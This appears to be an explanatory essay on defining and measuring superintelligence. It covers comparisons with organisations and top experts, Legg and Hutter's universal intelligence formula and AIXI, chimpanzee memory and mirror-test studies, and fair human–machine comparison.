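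In October 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had proved safety properties of 123 open-source software libraries. RBC-Ukraine's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО* ("Hidden Errors in Software") describes the method. Claude started with the libraries' existing fuzz tests, which feed a program huge numbers of inputs to try to make it fail, and turned them into mathematical specifications. It then proved that 239 entry points, the places where other software calls on a library, would not cause crashes under stated conditions. A separate program, Rocq, checked the proofs. Claude also repaired the bugs it found and wrote new proofs for the repaired code. One bug, in an image decoder, appeared only with about 64 megabytes of input and more than 2 gigabytes of memory.

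The seL4 team proved that the kernel's code matches its specification. This is a much stronger result than Claude's proofs, which cover only specific properties, such as not crashing, and apply to single-threaded programs for one type of processor in a simulated Linux environment. It would therefore overstate Claude's work to multiply its 123 libraries by seL4's 20 person-years and credit it with 2,460 person-years.

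The starting points were different too. Metz explains in *Cyber Defence* that someone has to write down how software should behave before an AI can prove that it does. The seL4 team had to specify an entire kernel, while Claude could work from existing tests. Claude could also use methods that people had developed since 2009. For a fair comparison, we would need to know how long experts would take to prove the same properties of the same 123 libraries.

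Counting lines of proof is an unreliable way to compare an AI with an organisation, because a wordier proof of the same theorem would give a higher figure. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* reports that Claude produced the first complete computer-checked proof of that theorem in 11 days, using 13 million lines. At the seL4 team's average of 10,000 lines per person-year, that would be 1,300 person-years of work. The theorem has a fixed statement, so an AI and a human team would be proving the same thing, but Claude's proof was the first, so there is no finished human project to compare it with.

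Even a perfect comparison with seL4 would cover only one ten-thousandth of the threshold's 200,000 person-years. AlphaFold has predicted more than 200 million protein structures, and *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* estimates that experimental methods would in some ways have needed millions of researcher-years to do the same. That is well above the threshold, but AlphaFold does only one kind of task.

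Famous unsolved problems also provide evidence, because whole research fields have already tried to solve them. Metz reports that OpenAI's technology took less than a week to solve the Navier-Stokes problem, which mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. On that problem, the technology outperformed an entire field. But the mathematicians were not a coordinated group working on it full time, and nobody knows how many person-years they spent on it.

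It is easier to show that a system falls short of a level than to show that it reaches one. Morris and colleagues point out that a tester can rule out a level by finding tasks that people can typically do and the system can't. The same approach works for organisations. If an AI can't do several different things that large organisations have already done within ten years, testers can conclude that it hasn't reached the 2026 threshold without assembling the experts.

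### How far above the best expert

The *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, compares AI with individual experts. It defines a "top-human-expert-dominating AI" (TED-AI) as one that is at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. An ASI must lead the best humans by twice as much as they lead the median professional.

To measure these gaps, the AI Futures Project imagines an unlimited supply of people from the same population, as if from parallel Earths. It finds the percentile the AI would reach among them and converts it to standard deviations above the median, using a bell curve. If s stands for the result, the condition is

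s(ASI) − s(best human) = 2 × [s(best human) − s(median)]

The median is zero on this scale, so the ASI must be three times as far above the median as the best human is. In a profession of a million people, the best is about 4.75 standard deviations above the median. An ASI would need to be 14.3 standard deviations above it, a level that about one person in 5 × 10^45 would reach. In a profession of 1,000 people, the best is about 3.1 standard deviations above the median, and an ASI would need to be 9.3 above, a level that about one person in 10^20 would reach.

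A small profession would therefore set a much easier standard. To avoid this, the project uses the same imaginary population for every task. It takes everyone who took the SAT, the American college admissions test, and treats them as if they had all been professionally trained in that task.

This is more precise than "greatly", but the precision comes from assuming a bell curve, and nobody has data on people 14 standard deviations above the median. The method also fails wherever human biology sets a limit. No one on any number of Earths could read a thousand books in a minute. If a system could, the formula would put it infinitely far above the median, and a system that read twice as fast as that would get the same score.

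The project also gives a more practical criterion, under which a TED-AI could fully automate 95% of remote-work jobs in the United States, given a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare. It wouldn't have to do them all at once, but it would need to be able to do any 10% of them with half of the country's AI computing power. An ASI would have to do the jobs at the higher level. Unlike the DeepMind threshold, this criterion limits the AI's computing power, and testers could begin with real jobs.

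*An Operational Kardashev-Style Scale for Autonomous AI* doesn't specify the size of its expert teams, so a team could have three members or 20,000. Its margin of two standard errors is far smaller than the AI Futures Project's.

*TasteVal* (2026) shows how different the two margins are. It compared AI systems with human experts on research taste, the skill of choosing experiments and learning from them. The best model, Anthropic's Opus 5.5, beat the expert baseline with a compute multiplier of 2.30 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). The whole interval lies above 1, so the model would roughly meet the two-standard-error criterion, but its true lead could be as small as 15% or more than fourfold. To apply the AI Futures Project's margin, a tester would also need to know how far the best researchers are above the median one.

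Opus 5.5 also cost about a thirtieth as much as the experts, so it might have done considerably better with the same budget. On the other hand, *TasteVal* used tasks that were easy to verify and gave quick feedback, which real research often doesn't.

When the researchers put their estimate into the AI Futures Model and assumed that the recent trend would continue, the median date for ASI moved from mid-2030 to late 2028. This shift came from measuring one ability, although the AI Futures Project's definition of ASI covers virtually all cognitive tasks. The project itself describes its model's conversion from AI research ability to general ability as very rough.

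A system's label also depends on the choice of reference group and margin. The table classifies a hypothetical AI that exactly equals the best human expert at every cognitive task.

| Source | What a superintelligence must surpass | Label for the hypothetical AI |
|---|---|---|
| Morris and colleagues | every individual | Exceptional AGI |
| Genewein and colleagues | large groups of experts | between AGI and ASI |
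| AI Futures Project | the best humans, by twice the gap between them and the median professional | TED-AI |
| Keep the Future Human | collective human expertise | full AGI |

On the 2023 grid, this AI would become a superintelligence if it improved slightly on every task, but it would still fall far short of the other three definitions.

Forecasts of AGI also vary with the definition used. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, cite a survey in which the median expert forecast was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, but 2116 for the full automation of labour. They also found that people who use the same definition and data often reach very different conclusions, so definitions don't explain all the disagreement.

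### Companies and democracies

Glen Weyl, an economist at Microsoft Research, argues that superintelligence has existed for thousands of years. According to Harvard Gazette's *Rethinking — and reframing — superintelligence*, he counts corporations, democracies, religions and cultures as superintelligences because they "manifest capabilities that humans do not have on their own". One of his examples is Kaizen, a system that Japanese factories adopted after the Second World War. Managers gave workers carefully chosen information about the wider production process, which helped them improve their own steps without anyone having to understand the whole car.

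If superintelligence only means being able to do things that no individual can, Weyl is right. No single person could design and build an airliner, but a manufacturer can. A definition based on individuals therefore needs some other reason to exclude the manufacturer.

One option is to count only machines as superintelligent. The 2023 grid does this when it puts Amazon Mechanical Turk, a service that pays people to do small online tasks, at Level 0, "General Non-AI". This excludes organisations from the definition, but it doesn't explain why a machine with the abilities of a large company would be something new.

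A better reason not to count organisations as superintelligent, and one that Bostrom gave, is that they are far better than individuals at work they can divide up, but not in virtually all domains. They therefore don't meet his definition or the one in the 2023 grid. If a company is bad at something, such as conversation, it can give the task to its best employee, but then it only equals that employee. A group can also do worse than one person if it coordinates badly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against more than 50,000 people, who voted online on each move.

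Weyl's argument is still a problem for definitions based on individuals. An AI could beat every expert at every task and still accomplish less than a large company on projects that thousands of people can share. Societies already have some experience of living with organisations that powerful. The 2026 threshold excludes existing companies and research fields, because it requires an AI to beat the best that such a group could do. But it would also exclude an AI that could replace any individual worker but not a whole research field.

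## Legg and Hutter's formula for the intelligence of any agent

Most of the definitions so far compare AI with people. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) proposed a formula that scores any agent without comparing it with people. An agent is anything that takes actions and can do better or worse at a goal, so a fly, a chess computer and a superintelligence would all have a place on one scale. Legg and Hutter wanted an absolute score, unlike an IQ, because a ranking among machines would change whenever somebody built a better one.

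Legg and Veness write in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) that the formula grew out of a survey of some 70 informal definitions of intelligence. Legg and Hutter summarized these as the ability to "achieve goals in a wide range of environments", then quantified each part of that phrase.

### Rewards and environments

An agent and its environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward, which is a number from 0 to 1, and the agent replies with an action. Nobody tells the agent the rules, so it has to work out from the rewards what to do, much as a dog learns a trick from treats. The same test can therefore apply to agents that don't understand language.

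Legg and Hutter give the example of a game in which two 50-cent coins are tossed each round. The player guesses how many heads will come up and wins both coins if the guess is right. With fair coins, the best strategy is always to guess one head, which wins half the time. But if each coin lands heads 90% of the time, two heads come up in 81% of rounds, so a player who keeps count will soon switch to guessing two.

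An agent's result in an environment is its expected total reward. Legg and Hutter allow only environments where the total reward never exceeds 1, so the result is always between 0 and 1. The coin game would qualify if its prizes started at 50 cents and halved every round. Legg and Hutter include every such environment that a computer could simulate, even if it involves chance, as long as a program can calculate the odds.

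There are infinitely many of these environments, so a simple average is impossible. Equal weights, however small, would add up to infinity, so some environments have to count for more than others.

### Why simple environments count for more

Legg and Hutter based the weights on Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the observations. IQ tests rely on it too. The expected continuation of 2, 4, 6, 8 is 10, although the formula 2k⁴ − 20k³ + 70k² − 98k + 48 also produces those four numbers and then continues with 58.

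Legg and Hutter measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, written K, which is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces something. A string of a trillion zeros has a low K because a very short program can print a zero a trillion times. A long string of random coin tosses almost always has a high K because no program much shorter than the string will produce it. The K of an environment is the length of the shortest program that describes it.

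An environment's weight is 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves it. This is also the chance of hitting on that program by tossing a coin for every bit. The full formula is

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

where Υ is the score of the agent π, V(π, μ) is its expected total reward in the environment μ, and Σ means adding up over all the environments.

Suppose there were only two environments: A, with a two-bit program, and B, with a three-bit one. A has a weight of 0.25 and B has a weight of 0.125. Agent 1 earns 0.2 in A and 1.0 in B, so it scores

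0.25 × 0.2 + 0.125 × 1.0 = 0.175

Agent 2 earns 0.9 in A and 0.1 in B, for a score of 0.2375. Agent 1 earns more in total, but Agent 2 scores higher because it does well in A, the simpler environment.

Deep Blue does badly on this measure. The rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe, so chess has a small weight, and Deep Blue can't do anything else. Legg and Hutter show that it would score lower than a very basic learning program that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations.

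The weights are open to dispute. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports linking intelligence to good decisions across many environments, but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for giving simpler environments more weight. One can accept the razor as advice about what to believe and still doubt that simple environments are the best place to look for intelligence. In *Measuring universal intelligence*, Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010) estimated that the 16 or so simplest environments would carry about 95% of the weight, so a genius who was careless at trivial tasks would score badly.

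Legg and Hutter justify the weighting by arguing that an intelligent agent applies Occam's razor, so a test should reward this, at least on average. They imagine someone who lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" for each in turn. Each "yes" wins the note, but saying "yes" to the thirteenth gets the player shot. A player who missed the pattern might say "no" to the thirteenth note and live, but "yes" was still the intelligent answer. A test that gave such environments as much weight as ordinary ones would reward luck.

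### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the programming language, so K has no definite value until someone chooses a reference machine, which is in effect a language. If A takes three bits and B takes two on another machine, the order of the two agents reverses.

| | Reward in A | Reward in B | Score if A has 2 bits and B has 3 | Score if A has 3 bits and B has 2 |
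|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 0.2 | 1.0 | 0.175 | 0.275 |
| Agent 2 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2375 | 0.1375 |

Agent 2's score is about 1.36 times Agent 1's on the first machine and half of Agent 1's on the second. Under the formula, "twice as intelligent" therefore has a meaning only relative to a particular machine.

The choice of machine can greatly change the weight the formula gives an environment. Any general-purpose machine can run another's programs with the help of a translation program of fixed length, so switching machines changes K by at most a constant. For many purposes this hardly matters, since another 100 bits make little difference to a file with a K of a million bits. But the formula weights each environment by 2^-K, so a 100-bit decrease in K multiplies the weight by 2^100, or about 10^30.

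Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can distort scores. They described an environment in which the first action brings either full reward for ever or none, and constructed weights that give this environment 99.9% of the total. Every agent that starts with the right action scores above 0.999, and every agent that starts with the wrong one scores below 0.001, whatever it does afterwards. They also proved that any agent a computer can run, even one that does nothing, can score as close as you like to the maximum with a suitable reference machine. They concluded that the measure, which Hutter had devised with Legg, is "entirely subjective".

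Defenders of the formula can reply that these machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter had already conceded in 2007 that the ranking of agents can depend on the machine, but they expected switching between simple machines to make little difference for highly intelligent agents.

But nobody has managed to define a natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to weight machines by how easily they simulate one another, but no stable set of weights exists. Another proposal is to allow only machines that need a short translation program to and from a standard one. As *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out, someone would then have to choose the standard machine.

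Leike and Hutter proved that no agent can do at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in some. If one could, the weights wouldn't matter in comparing the two, as with ability profiles. But wherever two agents first make different choices, there is an environment that rewards one of them for its choice and gives the other nothing. Defenders of the formula need these perverse environments to have very little weight, which again depends on the machine.

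### AIXI and the highest possible score

The agent with the highest possible score is AIXI, which Hutter devised before the formula existed. AIXI considers every computable environment that fits its experience so far. It starts with the weights 2^(−K), updates them as observations come in, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. It has the top score only if the test uses the same reference machine that AIXI does.

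No computer can run AIXI, so its use is theoretical. It sets the upper end of the scale, and mathematicians can use it to prove what even an ideal learner could not do. For example, Genewein and colleagues use it to describe the limit on how efficiently any system can learn from data.

The best agent on average need not be the best at any particular job. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) warns that you wouldn't want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, because AIXI starts with no knowledge of Earth. Google's self-driving system would drive better but do worse in environments unrelated to driving. Because AIXI starts without this knowledge, Genewein and colleagues say that a fair comparison with a trained language model would first have to give AIXI the same training data.

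Neither AIXI nor the score is computable, because K isn't. Proving that a program is the shortest one that produces a string requires ruling out every shorter program. Some of those programs run forever, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify all of them. A program that has run for a year might still print the string tomorrow. Someone who finds a 500-bit program that prints the string knows that K is at most 500, but has no general way to show that K isn't lower.

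Legg and Hutter don't think this disqualifies the definition. They compare it with the standard definition of a random sequence as one without any significant regularity. Nobody can check a sequence for every possible regularity, but if mathematicians defined randomness as passing a fixed set of tests, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all. Legg and Hutter argue that it is better to have a strict definition and keep improving the tests. This answers the complaint about computability well, but not the one about reference machines, because whether an infinite sequence is random doesn't depend on the choice of reference machine.

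### Testing software on random programs

Legg and Veness found a way to estimate the score without calculating K. They generate programs by choosing bits at random until each program is complete, and use each one as an environment. Short programs come up more often, so simple environments get their extra weight automatically. The agent's estimated score is its average reward over the sampled programs.

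They chose BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, as the reference machine and added an instruction that produces random output. To handle programs that never stop, they discarded any that needed more than 1,000 steps to respond. About 90% of programs met this limit. They used the first bit of each program to determine whether to reverse the sign of its rewards, so that an agent acting at random would average zero.

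They then tested a random agent and several learning programs, mostly on 10,000 environments each. When each trial lasted 100,000 turns, the agents ranked as they expected. From worst to best, they were the random agent, a program that only tracked the average reward for each action, three versions of a standard learning method called Q-learning, and MC-AIXI, a rough approximation of AIXI that a computer can run. In shorter trials MC-AIXI lost its lead because it learned more slowly.

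The ranking was much the same when Legg and Veness varied the number of symbols on BF's tape or reversed the order of its outputs. This suggests that small changes to the machine have little effect on the ranking, but all the machines were versions of BF. Legg and Veness explain that a language built around lists would favour agents that are good with lists, and one built around logical rules would favour agents that are good at logic. They also accept that no experiment can show that an intelligence test is "correct". Their experiment showed that the formula's ranking matches that of experts for a few simple programs whose order was not in much doubt.

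### Bringing in time

The formula ignores how long an agent takes to think and how much computing power it uses. The environment waits for the next action, so an agent that needs a century per move gets the same score as one that makes the same moves in a second. Bostrom's speed superintelligence would score no higher for being fast, though an agent does benefit from learning in fewer turns.

Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out of their formula. They argue that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person just because its brain was smaller. They also don't mind if an agent gets its answers from an impossibly large table, provided it performs well.

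Hernández-Orallo and Dowe object that ignoring time makes intelligence look too easy to build, because a program could search through every possibility, however long that took. They proposed an "anytime" test, which an examiner can stop at any moment and still get an estimate, though a longer test gives a better one.

Their test replaces K with a measure that a computer can calculate, the length of the environment's program plus the logarithm of its slowest response time. For example, a 10-bit program that needs up to 1,024 steps to respond has a complexity of 10 + log₂ 1,024 = 20. *Measuring Intelligence through Games* (2011) suggests a similar fix, based on a measure called the Speed Prior.

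The test also leaves out uninformative environments, such as those that give the same reward whatever the agent does. In the rest, rewards run from −1 to 1 and a random agent's expected reward is zero. The agent begins with the simplest environments and very short time slots, perhaps a microsecond. The environments get harder when it succeeds and easier when it fails, while the slots keep growing until even a slow agent has time to act. The examiner therefore doesn't need to know in advance whether the agent is a person, an ape or a fast program.

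Timing creates a new way to cheat, because an agent could act at random until it got lucky and then stop to protect its average. To prevent this, the test discounts an agent's most recent rewards if it has stopped acting. If the agent makes 20 moves in the first 30 seconds of a minute and then stops, only its first 10 rewards count at the end of that minute. If it keeps waiting, its score eventually falls to zero.

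### People against a simple learning program

In *Comparing humans and AI agents*, Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011) gave 20 people and the Q-learning algorithm a simplified version of this test that had no time limits and did not adapt to the player. The people were doctoral students, researchers and teaching staff from a university department, aged 20 to 50.

Each test consisted of seven small worlds with three to nine cells. Two figures called Good and Evil moved around each world in a repeating pattern, leaving positive and negative rewards in the cells they visited. The player moved from cell to cell and had to work out which figure was which and where each would go next. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, so that the images wouldn't reveal which figure was Evil. The smallest world lasted 20 steps and the largest 80, and all seven together lasted 350.

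The people earned an average reward of 0.237 per step and Q-learning earned 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.506). The reported statistics imply that any human lead was probably no more than about 0.05, but with only 20 people, they don't show that the two were equal. Both did worse as the patterns became more complex, with correlations of −0.26 for people and −0.44 for Q-learning.

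The comparison somewhat favoured the program. Before the test, the researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for Q-learning, with 1,000 practice sessions each, and picked one that worked well. They also restarted the program for each world, whereas people couldn't forget the previous one.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test was flawed, not that Q-learning was as intelligent as a university researcher. They mainly blamed the way the test chose environments. Randomly generated worlds with short patterns give agents little chance to use social skills or build on earlier knowledge. Legg and Veness similarly suspect that simple random patterns suit algorithms better than people.

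Another possibility, which Legg and Hutter raised in 2007, is that people really would score poorly on the full formula, because much of the human brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. If so, a system could beat people on the formula without surpassing them in the domains that Bostrom's definition covers. The trial can't settle this because it used only seven small worlds, while the formula covers all computable environments.

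### What DeepMind uses the formula for

Legg and Hutter both co-wrote the 2026 DeepMind paper that compares superintelligence with tens of thousands of experts. Genewein and colleagues do not calculate a score for any system, and they state that their use of the formula is "not literal". They use it to argue that intelligence is a continuum, with AGI some way along it, ASI well beyond that and AIXI at the end. On this view, they don't need exact thresholds for AGI and ASI as long as the gap between them is large.

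That is enough for a paper about how AI might develop after AGI, but a regulator or a court would need a threshold on the continuum, just as a doctor needs to know which temperature counts as a fever. The formula can't supply one because nobody knows the score of a typical person, a large company or a current AI model.

Genewein and colleagues also recognise that people may not care about performance averaged over all computable worlds. They mention the option of limiting the formula to tasks of "current and future human interest", or giving those tasks more weight. This would make a score more useful, but someone would have to decide which tasks interest people and how much each counts. Legg and Hutter had tried to avoid that choice by defining intelligence without reference to any culture or species.

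## A memory test given to chimpanzees and people

Psychologists who compare species usually give two kinds of animal the same task and compare the scores, rather than using a universal formula. In one of the best-known comparisons, a young chimpanzee outscored university students on a memory test. It had practised the task far more than they had, so its higher score may not mean it had a better memory. Anyone comparing people with AI can also mistake the effect of practice for a difference in ability.

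### Ayumu and the students

Inoue and Matsuzawa, in *Working memory of numerals in chimpanzees* (2007), studied three chimpanzee mothers and their young at Kyoto University. In 2004, when the young were four years old, the researchers began teaching the pairs to touch the numerals 1 to 9 in order on a screen. About a year later, the researchers began covering the remaining numerals with white squares as soon as a chimpanzee touched the first, so it had to remember where each one had been.

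For the comparison with people, the researchers limited how long the numerals were visible. Five numerals, such as 2, 3, 5, 8 and 9, appeared in random positions for 650, 430 or 210 milliseconds before white squares replaced them. The player had to touch the squares in the order of the hidden numerals. Guessing would succeed about once in 120 trials (5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 = 120). The shortest display lasts about as long as one eye movement, so nobody can look at the numerals one by one.

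The researchers tested Ayumu, who was the best of the young chimpanzees, his mother Ai, who was the best of the mothers, and nine university students. At the longest display, Ayumu and the students all got about 80% of trials right, according to Science News' *Chimp Champ*. At 210 milliseconds the students fell to about 40%, while Ayumu stayed at nearly 80%. Ai did worse than the average student. Inoue and Matsuzawa concluded that young chimpanzees have a better working memory for numerals than human adults. (Working memory holds information for a short time while a person or animal uses it.)

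### What practice changed

Inoue and Matsuzawa described the conditions as "exactly identical". The screen and the display times were the same, but each chimpanzee did 500 trials and each student did only 50. Ayumu had also done many sessions on the earlier versions of the task, and the students had done none.

Silberberg and Kearns (2009) report in *Memory for the order of briefly presented numerals in humans* that two people matched Ayumu's accuracy after practice. Collins recounts in *Humans 1, Chimps 0* that Peter Cook and Margaret Wilson then trained two university students until they did better than Ayumu. These results show that people can match Ayumu's score on five numerals, but four people are too few to show what a typical adult could achieve.

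Matsuzawa has not accepted that practice explains everything. According to The Signal (2007), he said that three students had trained for six months without catching up with the young chimpanzees. In *Primate Memory*, he maintains that no human has matched Ayumu's speed and accuracy on nine numerals in the version without a time limit, where the squares appear after the first touch. People can usually do this version too, but they need 10 to 20 seconds to memorise the positions first.

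Some independent evidence suggests that chimpanzees do better than people when the task uses more numerals. Roberts and Quillinan, in *The Chimp Challenge*, put a version of the timed task online, and about 170 people played it. With five numerals shown for 210 milliseconds, 66 players came within 5% of Ayumu's score. This overstates how good people are, because the researchers had picked out players who did well on five numerals. The online version was also easier because its numerals always ran from 1 without gaps. Even so, players got all nine numerals right in only 75 of 2,347 attempts (3%) at 210 milliseconds, and the best player at that level succeeded 18% of the time. Roberts and Quillinan cite reports of chimpanzees getting eight numerals right in 80% of trials.

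So chimpanzees may be better at the harder versions, but the practice was unequal here too. The median online player did 24 trials. The player who got 18% of the nine-numeral trials right had done 174 of them, while Ayumu had trained for years.

Any remaining gap may also not come from memory. Roberts and Quillinan cite evidence that chimpanzees move their eyes more often than people do and so scan a scene more effectively. Age could also matter. Inoue and Matsuzawa compared Ayumu's ability to eidetic imagery, an unusually detailed visual memory that some children have and most lose as they grow up, but they tested him only against adults. Collins also cites a 2022 review that questioned whether the task measures working memory at all and estimated that chimpanzees can hold about two items in it, roughly as many as a child of four or five.

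Giving two minds the same instructions therefore doesn't give them the same conditions. A resource budget should include practice as well as time, computing power, tools and copies. Equal practice on the task would still leave other differences, since the students had used numerals for most of their lives. Language models may also have been trained on thousands of similar puzzles, and a tester can't undo that training. But a tester can report scores at several stages, such as on the first attempt and after 500 trials. If one player reaches 80% after 50 trials and another needs 500, their final scores are equal, but the first learned much faster.

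### A bigger mirror for elephants

Lack of practice made the students' memory look worse than it was, and a badly designed test can hide an ability completely. In the mark test, which Gordon Gallup developed around 1970, a researcher puts a mark on an animal where the animal can see it only in a mirror. If the animal looks in the mirror and touches the mark on its own body, the researcher concludes that it recognises itself.

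According to the Los Angeles Times' *But do they all think they're fat?*, elephants had failed to recognise themselves in earlier experiments, but those used small mirrors that the animals could not reach. *Self-recognition in an Asian elephant* (Plotnik, de Waal and Reiss, 2006) used a mirror 2.4 metres high and wide, which the elephants could touch, rub against and try to look behind. One elephant, Happy, repeatedly touched an X on her forehead. She ignored an X in colourless paint, so she was probably not just reacting to the feel of the paint.

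The other elephants did not pass, but they may have recognised themselves and not cared about the mark. Plotnik pointed out in Live Science's *Elephant Self-Awareness Mirrors Humans* that elephants like to throw mud on themselves, whereas primates groom constantly. In *Elephants know when their bodies are obstacles to success*, Dale and Plotnik (2017) tested body awareness without a mirror. An elephant standing on a mat had to pick up a stick tied to the mat and pass it to a person, which it could do only after stepping off. The elephants stepped off significantly more often than in control trials where they didn't need to.

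People can fail the mark test as well. *Investigating Behavioral Responses to Mirrors and the Mark Test* cites a study in Kenya in which only two of 82 rural children passed or paid any attention to the mark. The other 80 may have had little experience with mirrors, and few people would conclude that they had no sense of self.

A pass is usually stronger evidence than a failure, but its strength depends on how often the animal passes. Mildener, Buchman and colleagues (2026), in *Evidence for mirror self-recognition in beluga whales (Delphinapterus leucas)*, tested four belugas. Two used the mirror to examine themselves, and one of those two passed only one of a series of mark tests, which is much weaker evidence than Happy's repeated touches.

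### Competence and performance

The linguist Noam Chomsky's 1965 distinction between competence and performance helps explain these cases. Competence is what a mind knows or can do, and performance is what it does on a particular occasion. A native English speaker who says "swimmed" by accident has made an error of performance, because the speaker still knows the right form.

Psychologists use the distinction to design better tests for infants. In experiments that only require them to look, babies stare longer at an object floating in the air than at one resting on a surface, so they seem to expect objects to fall. Perhaps they drop their favourite toys because they can't control their hands well, rather than because they know nothing about gravity.

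A fairer test can also confirm a difference. Chimpanzees that grow up among people don't learn to speak English, but this may be because their vocal tracts are unsuited to it. So researchers raised a chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, with a human family and taught him American Sign Language. He learned some words and short phrases but never mastered the grammar. This made it more likely that he lacked the competence for language and not just the means to express it.

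### Rules for comparing people with machines

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons*, Firestone (2020) argues that researchers should treat machines with the same care. He proposes three rules and supports each with an experiment on image classifiers (programs that label pictures).

His first rule is to give machines human limits. Classifiers sometimes mislabel a picture after changes too small for people to see. Some of these changes are too small for an ordinary screen to display, so a person looking at the screen doesn't see the same picture as the machine. Elsayed and colleagues put a model of the human retina in front of several classifiers and looked for changes that would still fool them. To make the classifiers label a cat as a dog, they had to add features that looked doglike to people too. People who saw the picture briefly also called it a dog.

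Firestone's second rule is to test people under the same limits as the machine. Some classifiers label meaningless patterns with high confidence as familiar objects, such as a crossword puzzle. A person would describe such a pattern as black and white bars, but the classifier can only pick a label from a fixed list. When Zhou and Firestone made people choose from the same kind of list, the people's choices matched the machine's more often than chance.

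His third rule is to adapt the task to each kind of mind where identical tasks would be misleading. A psychologist who studies how rats and people learn from rewards wouldn't offer dollars to both. In one experiment, people could recognise an object from a small patch of a picture, but their accuracy fell sharply when the patch got slightly smaller. The researchers had chosen the patches using people, and the machines' accuracy on them declined gradually. This seemed to show that machines recognised objects in a fundamentally different way, but when Funke and colleagues let the machines select their own patches, the machines' accuracy fell sharply too.

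Some differences between people and machines remain. Kim and colleagues trained nine classifiers to judge whether two shapes were the same or different, which is trivial for people, and all nine scored at or near chance. Firestone thinks this difference was real, because poorer eyesight wouldn't have helped the machines and both sides had the same two answers to choose from. The result applies only to those nine classifiers.

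*Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) applies the distinction between competence and performance to language models. Suppose a tester requires a model to answer a long multiplication problem in a single word but lets a person use pencil and paper. If the model fails, it may be only because it couldn't write out the steps. To make the comparison fair, the tester could let the model write them out or take away the person's paper.

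Firestone's rules help to show whether machines and people think alike, but his first rule can make it harder to tell whether a machine surpasses people. He mentions programs that beat the best human players at video games with the help of a complete view of the map and superhuman reaction times. Removing those advantages would show whether the programs have a better strategy, but it would also remove part of what they can do. Bostrom's speed superintelligence would lose the speed that makes it superior.

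A developer could also excuse every failure by blaming the test and claiming that the model has a hidden competence. Testers can check this claim by identifying what is supposedly holding the model back, removing it and testing again, as the researchers did with Nim. If the model still fails after several such attempts, the claim becomes much less believable.

*The Comparative Psychology of Artificial Intelligence* describes anthropofabulation, the bias of comparing a machine or an animal with an exaggerated idea of what people can do. The remedy is to give the same test to real people. For example, Live Science reports that more than half of chimpanzees typically fail the mark test, but nearly all the Kenyan children failed it too.

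### Strange intelligence

Better tests make individual scores more reliable, but the scores still don't fall into a single ranking. Chilson and Schwitzgebel argue that AI is likely to be a "strange intelligence", one that combines superhuman and subhuman abilities in patterns unfamiliar to people, who find human intelligence familiar only because it is their own. Such an intelligence can make surprising errors even in areas where it excels.

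Like Legg and Hutter, they define intelligence by success at achieving goals in different environments, but they stress that success with some goals and environments is weak evidence of success with others. This is true of animals too. According to *More Than One Cognition*, from the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Human History, chimpanzees, dogs and New Caledonian crows are each highly sophisticated in one area but perform poorly in others that researchers had expected to go with it.

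If minds can't be ranked on a single scale, a bizarre mistake doesn't show that a system is far below the human level. An image classifier that mistakes a strawberry for a toy poodle has a blind spot, but so do people, and we don't treat optical illusions as proof that humans lack general intelligence.

Firestone would attribute some of these strange errors to unfair tests. Chilson and Schwitzgebel accept that the machines may be responding sensibly to real features of the picture that people can't see, but regard this as evidence of a different kind of mind. The two views are compatible, because the retina experiment removed one source of strangeness and the same-or-different experiment found a strange weakness that remained.

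Chilson and Schwitzgebel want to abandon the usual sequence of narrow AI, AGI and superintelligence. They follow the philosopher Susan Schneider, who warns that we might be unprepared for superintelligence if we don't worry about it until an AI behaves just like a person. An AI could become far better than people at many things without having a human pattern of abilities.

### Ahead on every ability

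The best reply is that superintelligence doesn't require ranking all minds on a single line, because the weights don't matter when one system leads on every ability. Systems A and B in the earlier example (90 in mathematics and 30 in planning, against 60 and 55) have no definite order, but a system C that scored 95 and 60 would rank above both. Mathematicians call a ranking that can leave some pairs unranked a partial order. Similarly, a mind could exceed every human on every ability even if the humans had no definite order.

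Chilson and Schwitzgebel think such a mind is unlikely, though they don't claim it is impossible. They expect that people will probably keep some advantages as long as AI systems are built differently from human brains. The odds also depend heavily on the number of abilities compared. Suppose an AI has a 99% chance of beating people at any given ability, and the chances are independent. It has about a 37% chance of winning on all of 100 abilities (0.99^100), but only about one chance in 23,000 of winning on all of 1,000. Real abilities are not independent, so the true odds would be better, but a longer list would still make it harder to win on every ability.

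Requiring one mind to be better than another at every cognitive ability is also a stricter standard than people use when comparing themselves with other animals. Bats interpret sonar better than people do, and the chimpanzee Ayumu may still be better at remembering eight or nine numerals. If these count as cognitive abilities, humans don't rank above bats in the partial order, and may not rank above chimpanzees. Yet hardly anyone would conclude that humans are no more intelligent than these animals.

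Bostrom's definition avoids this problem by requiring superiority only in "virtually all domains of interest". We can then leave out sonar as uninteresting, and an AI could still qualify if humans kept a few advantages. Deciding which domains and exceptions matter is much easier than giving every ability an exact weight, and people who disagreed about the weights might still agree on the domains and exceptions. They would also have to check that any remaining human advantage was real, and not due to one side having more practice at the test.

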